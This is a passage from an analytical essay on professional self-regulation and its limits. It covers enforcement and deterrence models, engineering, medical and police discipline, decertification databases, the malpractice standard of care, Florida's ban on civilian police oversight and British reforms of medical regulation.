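Every stage of the complaint process affects that chance. Suppose somebody reports 60 per cent of violations, the board investigates 70 per cent of the reports, and 60 per cent of the investigations end in the penalty. Together these figures give a chance of only 25.2 per cent, which is just enough. If colleagues become less willing to report violations and the share reported falls to 30 per cent, the chance halves, and the penalty would have to rise to almost 800. A board may not have a penalty that large, since it can't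 do much more to a practitioner than take away his licence.

The threat of discipline is more likely to deter an accountant tempted by a bribe than an incompetent surgeon or a police officer who loses his temper. The surgeon and the officer may not be weighing the consequences, so discipline protects the public from them mainly by removing them from the work.

### Why members may prefer weak enforcement

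A self-regulating body can choose both how often it investigates its members and how heavily it punishes them. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this choice with bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange in mind, to which the American government delegates part of the regulation of financial markets. In the model, the self-regulator sets the chance that it will investigate an agent for fraud and a schedule of penalties, and the agents then compete for customers by offering them contracts. The model predicts that a self-regulator that wants to maximise its members' welfare will investigate less often than customers would choose.

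Members of an occupation can gain from weak enforcement even if none of them cheats. For example, a broker might invest a customer's money and sometimes earn an extra 100 that only he can see. He can hand it over, or keep it and report an ordinary return. The penalty if he is caught stealing is 400. If his association investigates a quarter of ordinary returns, he gains nothing on average by stealing. If it investigates only a tenth, he gains 60 on average, so the customer has to promise him a bonus of 60 for handing over the extra 100. A rival who offered to work for a smaller bonus would not win the customer, who would expect him to steal. Unless brokers can compete in some other way, such as by paying customers in advance, they all earn more because their association investigates less.

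This is why DeMarzo and his co-authors conclude that control of enforcement gives "substantial market power" to agents who otherwise compete. These brokers only need their association to investigate less to protect their income, while the North Carolina dentists had to drive out the teeth whiteners.

The model then adds a government that can enforce the rules itself. The threat of government enforcement makes the self-regulator investigate more, but only enough to keep the government out. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment and found that they held. Outside oversight could offset much of the members' market power even if the government was worse at enforcement than the profession.

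An outside enforcer may therefore be doing its job even if it never brings a case. If legislators closed it for lack of work, the profession might investigate its own members less often. But the threat of outside enforcement has to be credible. The FBI's inquiry in New York put little pressure on the police once federal officials had privately agreed to suspend it.

The model leaves out that a scandal involving one broker can drive customers away from honest brokers, which gives members a reason to want strict enforcement. It also assumes that customers can choose whom to hire and what to pay. People under arrest can do neither, so the police have no such fees to protect, and any leniency towards officers needs another explanation.

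### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a lobby with at least 1,500 people in it. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

In the original design, the fourth-floor and second-floor walkways hung from the same long steel rods. The company making the steelwork asked to use two sets of shorter rods instead, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections supporting the fourth-floor walkway. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change and recommended it to the architect without checking that it was safe. He also never reviewed the manufacturer's detailed drawings, although his firm's policies required it. Jack Gillum, the *engineer of record*, who takes legal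 responsibility for a structure's design, had put his professional seal on the engineering drawings.

Missouri's licensing board sought to discipline both men, and a separate state commission heard the evidence. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the result in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). It agreed that Duncan had shown "conscious indifference" to a duty he could not delegate. Gillum had been grossly negligent because he failed to make sure the designs and drawings were structurally sound before he sealed them. Both lost their licences in Missouri.

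The ruling matters because several firms work on a large building, and each can assume that another has checked a particular joint. If the engineer who seals the design answers for all of it, he has a strong reason to find out who checked what. Missouri's rule *Engineer of Record and Specialty Engineers* now sets out each engineer's responsibilities when a project has more than one. Here discipline clearly raised the standard that the profession expects of its members. Any gain in building safety is much harder to show, because collapses this deadly are so rare.

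The case was also unusually hard to ignore because a federal agency, the National Bureau of Standards, had examined the collapse. The engineers' board therefore did not depend on a colleague coming forward. The American Society of Civil Engineers, which does not issue licences, imposed its own lighter penalty of three years' exclusion from membership (ASCE, 2007).

### Medical boards and *The Licensing Racket*

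Medical boards more often deal with harm to one patient at a time, which rarely attracts a federal investigation. Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) argues that these boards are too lenient with plainly dangerous doctors. One of her cases is Michael LaPaglia, a Tennessee doctor who sold controlled drugs from his home, committed fraud and prescribed illegally. The state's Board of Medical Examiners suspended him but later reinstated his licence, according to a Cato Institute review of the book. In another case, Tennessee's nursing board chose not to discipline a nurse who had prescribed one patient enough controlled drugs for him to take 51 pills a day.

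Vanderbilt Law School quotes Allensworth describing board members as "primed to see the humanity in their fallen colleagues". She does not think they simply protect their friends. They also have too little information and few resources for finding misconduct. In *The Fallen Professional*, she accepts that they are right to worry about what even a mild penalty can do to a career. Insurers would not accept LaPaglia, and no employer would hire him.

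This sympathy makes severe penalties less useful than they look. In the deterrence condition, doubling the penalty makes up for halving the chance of punishment. But board members who know that a penalty will ruin a colleague may become less willing to impose it, so raising the penalty may also lower the chance of punishment. A physician on the board can easily imagine being the doctor facing discipline, but will probably never meet that doctor's next patient.

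Boards seem to find it easier to act against people outside the profession. Minding the Campus' *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025) reports from Allensworth's data that boards are ten times more likely to act against unlicensed workers than to respond to consumers' complaints. In one example, licensed alarm contractors escaped punishment after repeated complaints, while people without a licence faced large fines for helping neighbours install security cameras. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since a board can check its register to prove that someone has no licence but needs expert witnesses to prove that a surgeon was careless. Even so, the unlicensed helpers had given customers much less cause for concern than the contractors had.

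The individual cases don't show how often boards make such mistakes. For example, a board may have good reason to let a doctor return to work after addiction treatment, but readers hear about the decision only if he harms someone again. The book explains more convincingly why boards make these mistakes. Board members hear the accused doctor describe his ruined career, and they work with people much like him.

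### Union contracts and Florida's sheriffs' deputies

Police discipline usually starts with the officer's employer. The department investigates the complaint, the chief decides on a penalty, and the officer can often appeal. Many police union contracts make discipline harder by giving officers extra procedural rights. Criminal Legal News lists some of the rights of Florida deputies, including the right to know what an investigation is about before being questioned and the right to obtain all the witness statements. The statements can help an innocent deputy answer the accusation, but a guilty deputy who reads them before his interview can also adjust his story to fit them.

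Until 2003, police officers in Florida could bargain collectively but county sheriffs' deputies could not. The Florida Supreme Court then extended the right to deputies, and many of them unionised. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2022) tests whether bargaining rights affect misconduct by comparing violent misconduct in sheriffs' offices and police departments, using state records from 1996 to 2015. Anything that affected all Florida officers, such as a rise in crime, should have changed the figures for both groups. The paper found that violent misconduct rose in sheriffs' offices relative to police departments, and in ProMarket the researchers describe the increases as large.

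This is better evidence than a comparison of unionised and non-unionised forces, which may differ in many other ways. Something else could still have affected only sheriffs' offices at about the same time. Bad record-keeping is an unlikely explanation, because if union protection makes misconduct harder to prove, fewer incidents should reach the state's records, and the true increase may have been larger.

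The study provides less evidence on which union protections matter. Dharmapala and colleagues estimate that violence rose further after deputies signed contracts, but this additional effect was not statistically significant. Deputies may have felt safer as soon as they had a union, or sheriffs may have become more cautious about discipline before any contract existed. Bargaining also tends to raise wages, which could improve behaviour by attracting better recruits and giving them more to lose. If that happened in Florida, it did not offset whatever made violence more common.

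### Dismissed officers who find another department

When a police department dismisses an officer, another may hire him. *Wandering officers* are those who lose a police job, or resign to avoid losing one, and then find work at another agency. In *The Wandering Officer* (2020), Grunwald and Rappaport studied 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. In an average year, just under 1,100 officers who had been fired were working in the state, about 3 per cent of the total.

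Officers who had been fired from their last job took a long time to find another. They tended to move to smaller agencies with less money, in areas with slightly more residents of colour. They were also more likely than other new hires, both rookies and experienced officers who had never been fired, to lose their next job or to receive a complaint for a "moral character violation", which covers conduct such as physical and sexual abuse. Grunwald told the *Washington Post* that they were fired about twice as often, according to TribLive.

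The researchers could not tell exactly why each department had fired an officer, and a chief may watch a new officer more closely if he knows about an earlier dismissal. But a chief deciding whom to hire does not need to know the cause, because a previous dismissal predicts trouble. An agency that ignores it takes a risk with the people it polices.

Chiefs take the risk anyway because small departments may have no better applicants and training a rookie costs money. The article describes two cases. Tim Loehmann, who shot and killed twelve-year-old Tamir Rice in Cleveland in 2014, had left another Ohio department after his supervisors decided that he could not cope with stress. Cleveland hired him without reading his file. A Texas drugs task force hired Tom Coleman even though its background check had revealed discipline problems. In 1999 his uncorroborated evidence led to the arrest of about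 a fifth of the Black adults in Tulia, and the governor later pardoned the defendants. Better records might have stopped Cleveland from hiring Loehmann, but the Texas task force already knew about Coleman's discipline problems when it hired him.

### Taking away an officer's certificate

Decertification is meant to solve this problem, since no department in the state can legally hire an officer who has lost his certificate. Dwivedi (2025), in *A Statutory Analysis of the Legal Landscape of Police Decertification*, reports that only Rhode Island had no such system in June 2025. Almost every state with a system can decertify an officer for a felony conviction, and about 77 per cent can do so for dishonesty. About 46 per cent let decertified officers regain their certificates, mostly under conditions.

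States have recently decertified many more police officers. Virginia decertified 6 in 2019 and 83 in 2025, according to WTKR's *What happens when police break the law?*. In 2021 Indiana began to allow decertification for one serious misdemeanour instead of two, or for criminal conduct without a conviction. It has since decertified more than 100 officers, compared with 16 from 2014 to 2020. The increases followed broader laws, so they don't mean that officers are behaving worse.

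Some cases still never reach Indiana's board. Departments must report officers who may qualify for decertification but face no penalty for failing to, and board officials rely partly on internet searches and local news to find cases. Mirror Indy's *Indiana tried to target problem cops* (2026) describes an Indianapolis officer who faced felony charges of domestic battery and pleaded guilty in 2023 to a misdemeanour that could have been grounds for decertification. A small department hired him the next year, and its chief told reporters that he believed the case had been dismissed. Dwivedi found that only about 27 per cent of states expressly penalise departments that fail to report misconduct.

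Washington State gave its police certification body, the Criminal Justice Training Commission, stronger powers in 2021. Nearly half of the cases it closed over the next three years ended in decertification, according to Connecticut Public's *Decertifying a police officer for excessive force is rare* (2024). The commission decertified about 125 officers in that period, roughly as many as in the previous decade. But the decertification rate excludes open cases, and InvestigateWest's *A 2021 law expanded Washington’s power to decertify police* (2026) reported a backlog of more than 1,500 cases by August 2026.

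One of the officers they investigated was the police chief of Soap Lake, a small city in Washington. State auditors found that he had bought a broken police car for $1 from another city, repaired it with city resources and sold it to a third city's police department for $7,500, which he kept. The commission decided in 2023 that this did not justify taking his certificate. Soap Lake dismissed him in 2025 over a different matter, and the commission is now investigating him. He denies wrongdoing and is still certified.

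### What the national databases contain

An officer who loses his certificate in one state can apply for a job in another, so departments need to see each other's records. The main system for sharing them is the National Decertification Index, run by IADLEST, an association of the state officials who set police standards. In October 2025 it listed 58,185 actions from 50 certifying agencies, according to IADLEST's *About NDI*. One of the index's managers said in Michigan Public's *Trump took down police misconduct database* (2025) that the share of police departments using it had risen from 23 to 71 per cent in five years.

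The index lists actions against certificates, so it won't usually reveal an officer who was fired but never decertified. Most of the officers in Grunwald and Rappaport's study could still work legally in Florida. A listing also doesn't necessarily prevent a department from hiring someone, but it signals that the chief should contact the state that took the action.

A fuller database briefly covered federal officers. The Justice Department opened the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database in December 2023 to record dismissals, criminal convictions, serious disciplinary findings and resignations during investigations. All 94 participating federal agencies, which employed about 148,000 officers, submitted records or reported that they had none. The database held records of 4,790 incidents. State and local police could contribute voluntarily.

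President Trump rescinded the order behind the database on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the department shut it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Deactivates the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* (2025) reports that agencies searched it 9,985 times in the first eight months of 2024. Only 25 of those searches showed that an applicant had a record at another agency. This suggests that wandering was uncommon among federal officers, although some with bad records may not have applied because they knew agencies would check.

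The federal database was still closed in September 2026, when four civil rights groups sued the Justice Department for records about the shutdown, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14148 rescinds executive order that established a database*. A bill named after George Floyd would have created a public register of complaints and discipline for police at every level, including complaints that investigators had found baseless. It would also have made some federal grants conditional on taking part.

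### The case for officers' procedural rights

Police1 reports that some police organisations objected to the federal database because they thought officers would not get a fair chance to challenge their inclusion. The order that created the database required a procedure for officers to review their records and ask for corrections. The worry is still reasonable, because a false entry could end an officer's career in every state, and he might never know why he wasn't getting interviews.

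Officers also face accusations that doctors rarely do. People they arrest have a reason to complain about them, and a chief under political pressure may want somebody to blame. American police departments once hired and fired at the will of ward bosses, and rules that made dismissal difficult helped end this. Notice of the charge, a chance to reply and an appeal to someone not involved in the original decision protect an honest officer from unfair punishment.

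Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. The simple condition assumes that people who obey the rules are never punished. If *q* is the chance that an innocent officer is punished, breaking the rules raises his risk by only *p* − *q*, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *g*. In the earlier example, a 25 per cent chance of a penalty of 400 was just enough to offset a gain of 100. If innocent officers face a 5 per cent chance of the same penalty, guilty officers must face a 30 per cent chance to offset the same gain. Fair hearings that reduce mistakes therefore improve deterrence and treat officers better.

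That argument supports rights that help investigators tell innocent officers from guilty ones. It gives much weaker support to rights that mainly delay a case, or that let an officer study the evidence before he first explains himself. If an officer saw the witness statements between his interview and the hearing, he would still have time to answer them. Police unions and their critics tend to defend or attack all these rights as a group.

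How clearly the law defines misconduct also matters. About 79 per cent of the states in Dwivedi's study can decertify an officer for unprofessional conduct, a phrase that could cover almost anything. Derek Sanders, a sheriff who supports Washington's 2021 expansion of its law, said some officers feared the state would decertify anyone who posted a picture with Trump.

In 2026 Washington went further and required sheriffs and police chiefs to lose their posts if the state decertifies them. Sheriffs there are elected, and The Center Square's *New sheriff decertification law aims for public trust* (2026) reports their objection that a board appointed by the governor could remove them for things they say. Some proposed a recall vote instead. Voters are a poor check on misconduct that a sheriff hides, but they can judge his public statements. A law that limited removal to crimes, dishonesty and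 abuse of power would answer most of the sheriffs' complaint.

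## How professional standing becomes legal protection from outsiders

A patient who gets nowhere with a medical board can still sue her doctor. The judge and jury are outside the medical profession, and they can make the doctor or his insurer pay her. But in most American malpractice cases, the jurors rely on doctors to tell them what other doctors do, and they judge the defendant by that standard rather than by their own view of how careful a doctor should be.

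### Tugboats, eye tests and customary care

In an ordinary negligence case, a business cannot escape liability by proving that its competitors were just as careless. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision against the owners of two tugs that had lost barges of coal in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but he would not let an industry set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

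Doctors have usually had a more generous rule, the *customary care standard*, under which a court judges a professional's conduct by the accepted practice of the profession. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes the conventional view that only professionals have this "unique privilege". A patient normally needs an expert witness, usually a doctor in the same field, to testify what accepted practice was and how the defendant fell short of it. If she cannot find one, the judge will usually dismiss her case. A defendant who followed accepted practice usually wins, even if the jurors think the practice was poor.

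Judging doctors by what their colleagues do is sensible because jurors see only the patient whose treatment failed, and they can't easily tell bad treatment from bad luck. A doctor also needs to know in advance what the law expects, and it is easier to find out what colleagues do than to guess what a jury will think years later.

The drawback is that a patient cannot win if a whole specialty is careless. Hospitals also have little legal reason to adopt a better method early, because they are fairly safe from lawsuits if they do what other hospitals do. A tug owner, by contrast, has a reason to buy a radio before his competitors do. The patient also depends on doctors being willing to testify against each other, even though the profession's early codes told them to keep their criticism from the public.

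The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 1974. Barbara Helling had seen the same ophthalmologists for years before they tested her for glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye can destroy sight. She was 32 by then and had permanently lost much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. A jury found for the doctors. The state Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held that the doctors had been negligent even though they had followed their profession's usual practice, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

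The doctors had a better defence than the court recognised. Suppose, for illustration, that a test cost $5 and gave a misleadingly high reading for 1 per cent of healthy patients. Ophthalmologists would have to spend $125,000 on tests to find one young patient with glaucoma, and about 250 healthy people would need further tests for every real case. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but the answer depends on medical facts, and the court did not consider false alarms. Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard the next year, although the state's Supreme Court later read the new statute narrowly. Few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*.

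A broader move away from custom came fifty years later. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, finished a *Restatement* of the law on medical malpractice. Courts often follow the institute's *Restatements* but do not have to. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a page of notes for law students, describes the new standard as "informed, but not determined" by custom. Under this standard, a doctor must provide the care that similar doctors would regard as competent in similar circumstances. According to epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary for clinicians, juries may override customary practice.

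What doctors do can be quite different from what they regard as competent. If most surgeons in a region skipped a safety checklist that they all agreed they should use, custom would protect them but the new standard would not. The new standard still relies heavily on doctors' opinions. Helling's ophthalmologists and their colleagues probably thought their practice was competent, so Helling might lose under the new standard too, unless the jurors were willing to overrule the profession.

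The change will also be slow. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, write that states may adopt it at different times and to different degrees, and that for now many courts will still rely a good deal on prevailing practice. (Custom is an even poorer guide in a field that has no settled practice, an objection that the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma considers in her proposal to license AI engineers.)

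### Confidential peer review

When an operation goes badly, the hospital's doctors often review it among themselves. Almost every American state keeps at least some records of this *peer review* out of court. A patient's lawyer can usually still get the patient's medical records and question the people who were in the operating room, but cannot find out what the reviewers said or concluded.

The argument for confidentiality is that doctors will be candid only if nobody can use their words against them or their colleagues. A surgeon who expects a patient's lawyer to read the minutes has good reason to say little, and the hospital may repeat the mistake. A federal court accepted this argument in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). In 2005 Congress added protection for safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations.

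The confidentiality of peer review makes it harder for an injured patient to prove, as she must, that her doctor fell below his profession's customary standard of care. If his colleagues have already met and decided that he did, she cannot tell the jury, and his next patient will not hear about it.

Doctors can also use peer review against a competitor. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the local clinic and set up his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in peer-review proceedings to end his right to work at the town's only hospital. He sued them, and in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) the US Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise their decisions. In 2015 the Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board for the same reason.

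Keeping peer review confidential makes care safer only if it makes doctors more candid and hospitals then act on what they learn. In 1999 the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared American states and found no sign that hospitals disciplined more doctors where the law protected peer review more strongly. This is fairly weak evidence against the candour argument, because a frank discussion can improve care without leading to discipline.

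Comparing patients' results before and after a change in the law would be a better test. Florida made such a change in 2004, when voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical mistakes. A state could also keep the doctors' discussion confidential, so that they could speak freely, but let the patient learn whether they thought her treatment was substandard.

In Florida, a complaint about a police officer is confidential while the department investigates it, and anyone involved who deliberately leaks information commits a crime. The file becomes a public record once the case is closed, and the law presumes the investigation is over if the department makes no finding within 45 days. Until July 2024, cities could ask a panel of residents to read and comment on these closed files.

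### Florida's ban on civilian oversight of investigations

These panels already had limited powers. The Florida Attorney General's *Law Enforcement Officers' Bill of Rights* (2004), an informal opinion for the city of Key West, treated the procedure in state law as the only way to investigate complaints about officers. Miami's Civilian Investigative Panel continued its investigations despite the opinion.

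In March 2009 someone complained to the panel about a traffic stop by police lieutenant Freddy D'Agastino. The department investigated first, interviewing the complainant and three officers under oath, and called the result inconclusive because no independent witness could confirm either account. Nine days later the panel ordered D'Agastino to testify. He and the Fraternal Order of Police went to court, but a trial judge and then a divided appeals court sided with the city, according to FindLaw's *D'Agastino v. City of Miami*.

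In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court held in *D'Agastino v. City of Miami* that state law prevented a city from compelling a police officer to testify in a civilian oversight panel's investigation, according to Justia. But the court rejected a broader challenge to the panel, FlaglerLive reported. Panels could still review closed files and order other people to testify.

The Florida Legislature's *House Bill No. 601* (2024) removed most of the power that cities and counties still had to oversee police. Since 1 July 2024, they may not enforce their own rules for investigating complaints about officers, or any ordinance on "civilian oversight" of a police department's investigations. A sheriff or police chief may set up a board to review policies and procedures, but appoints all three to seven members, one of whom must be a retired officer.

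Wyman Duggan, the Republican who sponsored the bill, objected that members of civilian boards "may have no qualifications or expertise" and that their procedures had no standards. He wanted investigations held in regulated forums with uniform procedures, according to WLRN's *Civilian police oversight in Florida crumbles after new law kicks in* (2025). Police leaders had made a similar argument about expertise in the 1960s. Yet Duggan's law requires expertise only from the retired officer on a chief's board. The other members, whom the chief now chooses, may know as little about policing as the residents they replace.

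The existing system of discipline gave supporters a better argument. The Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2024) notes that the law does not affect internal affairs investigations, criminal investigations or the powers of the state commission that certifies officers. The commission can reprimand an officer, suspend the officer's certificate for up to two years or revoke it. It can open a case after a verifiable complaint from a citizen, so it does not depend entirely on the officer's department.

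But the commission decides whether an officer keeps his certificate, and a prosecutor decides whether to charge him. Neither has the job of checking whether a department investigates ordinary complaints properly, which is what many of the panels did. A department that wrongly clears an officer of rudeness or an unjustified search may therefore never have to explain itself to anyone outside.

Steve Zona, a supporter of the law and former state president of the Fraternal Order of Police, said the goal was to eliminate the boards altogether. He told Fresh Take Florida, a University of Florida news service, in a story carried by WLRN, that he thought the boards existed only to make the community think something was being done. Danny Alvarez, a co-sponsor of the law, was also general counsel to a police union in Tampa, according to Orlando Weekly.

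The ACLU of Florida (2024) urged cities not to overreact. One of its lawyers argued that commenting on a finished investigation was neither investigation nor oversight, so the boards could continue. Tampa's city attorney, Andrea Zelman, told her council that it was oversight and that the city had to dissolve its board. Her reading seems more natural, and the House staff analysis uses "oversight" to describe reviewing closed files. But the statute does not require any board to close, and it does not obviously stop a city from keeping an independent board that looks only at policies.

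Most cities closed their boards anyway. WLRN reported in January 2025 that at least 15 of the 20 or more boards active before the law had dissolved or stopped work, including those in Orlando, Tampa and St. Petersburg. Kissimmee's board ended the day before the law took effect, according to ClickOrlando's *Kissimmee debates reinstating police oversight board amid calls for transparency* (2024). Tallahassee's commissioners voted three to two to dissolve theirs, according to WFSU's *Tallahassee Commissioners dissolve Citizens Police Review Board* (2025). The five boards that kept going were in Key West, Gainesville, Lakeland, Ormond Beach and Indian River County. In Key West, the police department's internal affairs officer attends every board meeting.

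About 76 per cent of voters had approved the creation of Miami's panel, which cost about $1.3 million a year, compared with about $345 million for the police department. The panel's director, Rodney Jacobs, tried to keep it open by offering to give up its power to investigate, but the city refused and cut off its funding, according to the South Florida Times (2024). The panel sued the city to stay open but closed in September 2024. No court seems to have ruled on its claim, so it is still unclear whether the law required so many boards to close.

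Tampa's police chief set up a new panel under the law. Carlos Valdes, who had chaired the old board, joined it and felt more optimistic after the first meeting than he had expected. But the new panel meets every three months instead of monthly, nobody records its meetings, and it discusses policies instead of closed cases. The chief may well get useful advice from such a panel, but the public can't learn from it how he handles complaints, as it could through the old board.

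The evidence that civilian boards improve policing is also limited. WLRN cites a 2022 study by the LeRoy Collins Institute at Florida State University, which found a reduction in arrest rates for Black people in cities with review boards. But those cities may have changed their policing in other ways, and arrest rates do not measure misconduct. Florida's legislators could reasonably doubt how much the boards achieved, but that doubt is a reason to measure the boards' results and only a weak reason to ban them everywhere.

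### Tennessee's replacement for oversight boards

Tennessee had acted a year earlier and allowed slightly more outside oversight. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 591* (2023) gave existing oversight boards 120 days from 1 July 2023 to become "police advisory and review committees" or close. *Legislature poised to dissolve community-led police oversight boards in Nashville and Memphis* reported that only those two cities had boards the bill would dissolve. Elaine Davis, the House sponsor, said she wanted statewide standards and took Knoxville's existing committee as her model. Nashville later set up a new review board within the law's limits.

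The mayor appoints the seven members of a committee, and the local council confirms them. The committee's director must send any sworn complaint to the police department's internal affairs unit within three business days. After the unit closes its investigation, the director can read the file and decide whether the investigation is complete. If it is not, the committee can ask the department to look again. The committee cannot investigate complaints itself, issue subpoenas or order the chief to discipline anyone. The council can issue a subpoena on its behalf, but only for specified documents that are not confidential.

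The committee also cannot review a case if the person who complained has sued the city or threatened to. This may keep the review from interfering with the lawsuit. But people seriously injured by officers are among the most likely to sue, so the committee may never examine some of the worst cases.

Unlike a chief's board in Florida, a Tennessee committee can still embarrass a police department over its handling of complaints. Its meetings are open to the public. At least once a year it must report to the mayor, the council and the chairs of three state legislative committees, comparing its own conclusions with those of internal affairs and describing what the chief did. The committee therefore provides some external scrutiny, although it depends on the department to gather the evidence.

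The law also addresses the complaint that outsiders know nothing about policing. Members must complete a course run by the police department within six months, and the director must have experience as an investigator. If lack of expertise had been the main problem, legislators could have imposed these requirements and let the boards keep investigating. Former law enforcement officials already led the Nashville and Memphis boards, according to Bolts' *Our Voices Don't Matter*, and both leaders dismissed the new committees as powerless.

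Ballotpedia's *Bargaining in Blue* quotes Jill Fitcheard, the director of Nashville's board, as warning that without a separate body able to investigate, "the police will continue to police themselves". Other opponents pointed to Tyre Nichols, who died in January 2023 after five Memphis officers beat him (Associated Press, 2023). Prosecutors can act on a killing like that without an oversight board, so the boards mattered more for complaints that no prosecutor would take up.

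### Protections that do not depend on being a profession

Police officers have other legal protections that have little to do with professional standards. One way to distinguish these from protections based on professional standing is to ask whether a protection would still make sense if nobody believed the occupation had special knowledge. The customary care standard would not, because there would be no reason to let doctors define careful treatment.

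*Qualified immunity* would be unaffected. It protects American officials, including police officers, prison guards and school principals, from having to pay damages for violating someone's constitutional rights unless the law had already clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The usual justification is that officials could not do their jobs if they risked ruin whenever the law was unclear. Judges decide what was clearly established, mostly from earlier court decisions, and an officer does not win just by proving that his colleagues would have done the same.

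Judges can hold a common police practice unconstitutional. They may hear evidence about how other departments train their officers and then decide that the training is wrong. In this respect the law treats police officers more like tug owners than like doctors, although the constitutional rule on police force sounds closer to customary care because courts ask what a reasonable officer would have done in the same position.

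Union contracts and civil service rules protect police officers as employees. Much of Florida's police bill of rights does too, by requiring interviews at a reasonable hour and banning offensive language during questioning. These rights don't depend on professional status, so a legislature could also give them to bus drivers.

Florida's 2024 law gets its legal force from the state's power over its cities, and its stated aim is to treat officers uniformly, but Duggan's case against the boards relied on the professional claim that unqualified people should not judge the police. The law and qualified immunity limit outside scrutiny of the police in different ways, so anyone who wants more scrutiny has to know which protection is in the way. If Congress abolished qualified immunity, more people could win damages from officers, but Florida's police departments would still control the investigation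 of complaints. Florida could restore its civilian boards and let them read the files again, but an officer could still claim immunity in court.

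## What changes when outsiders share or take over regulation

Unlike Florida, which removed outsiders from police complaints, other governments have given them a role in regulating a profession, usually after a scandal. The mildest approach is to give lay members at least half the seats on the profession's own board. They are meant to counter practitioners' sympathy for accused colleagues and interest in keeping competitors out, but this works only if the lay members attend meetings and are willing to outvote the experts.

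A government can also leave the boards in place and create a regulator to oversee them. If that regulator can appeal the boards' decisions, it can make a board defend letting a dangerous doctor off, which patients in America usually cannot do.

Another reform separates the people who investigate cases from the people who decide them. When one board does both, it judges its own investigations. Practitioners fear that it will convict to justify a long investigation, and patients fear that it will drop a case that embarrasses it. A separate tribunal addresses the practitioners' fear more than the patients', because it never hears the cases that investigators decide not to bring.

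The most drastic option is to transfer all regulation to a public body, which writes the rules, inspects the work and punishes violations. This makes sense when the profession controls funding and standards as well as discipline. The new body still has to hire people who understand the work, and whoever appoints its leaders gains some of the influence the profession loses.

### British medicine after Bristol and Shipman

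The General Medical Council (GMC) has kept Britain's register of doctors since 1858 and can strike a doctor off it. In the late 1990s it had 104 members. Doctors elected 54 of them, universities and medical colleges chose another 25, and the remaining 25 were lay members.

At that time the Bristol Royal Infirmary was becoming notorious for its heart surgery on babies. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who arrived in 1988, had collected figures on deaths and shown them to senior colleagues, but the unit kept operating. In 1998 the GMC struck off a surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, also a doctor, and restricted a second surgeon's practice. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. Kennedy criticised a "club culture" that gave a few people too much control.

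The second scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. A jury convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith later put the total at about 250. The GMC had known since 1976 that he had forged prescriptions to feed his addiction to an opioid, and had let him go on practising with a warning. In 2004 Smith concluded that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests before patients' safety. She wanted to separate the investigation of doctors from the decision about what to do with them, so that the GMC no longer controlled both.

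But the Shipman case also shows the risk of relying on outsiders. In March 1998 another local doctor, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police had the powers they needed, but the detective in charge could not handle the investigation and soon closed it. Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

The government changed the GMC in stages. By 2009 half its members were lay, and doctors no longer elected any of them. Ending elections may matter as much as adding lay members, because a member who needs colleagues' votes has a reason to go easy on them. From 2008 disciplinary panels no longer had to be sure of misconduct, only to find it more likely than not, which raises the chance that a guilty doctor is punished. Since late 2012 doctors have had to *revalidate*, normally every five years, by showing through annual appraisals that they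 are still fit to practise. This partly answers Kessel's old complaint about medical licences.

Parliament legislated for a fully separate body to decide cases, but a new government scrapped it before it heard any. Instead, in 2012 the General Medical Council set up a tribunal service with its own management. Each panel must include at least one doctor and one lay person, so it has some medical knowledge but doctors don't decide alone.

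After Bristol, Parliament created an overseer for the health regulators, now called the Professional Standards Authority (PSA). It reviews ten regulators, including the GMC, and can ask the High Court to overturn a penalty that is too light to protect the public. It does not take over patients' complaints, and it relies mostly on publicity to get a regulator to change. The PSA's *Standards for Regulators and Accredited Registers (2026)* combines the standards for these statutory regulators with those for accredited registers, which cover occupations that don't require a licence, such as counselling and hypnotherapy. By accrediting these registers, the PSA is in effect vouching for a form of certification.

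An overseer that judges regulators against written standards can miss serious problems. The Nursing and Midwifery Council was meeting all but one of the Professional Standards Authority's 18 standards when a whistleblower went to a newspaper in 2023. The Authority had criticised the council's delays for years, but an independent review in 2024 found a worse problem, a toxic culture in which bullying and racism had damaged the handling of cases.

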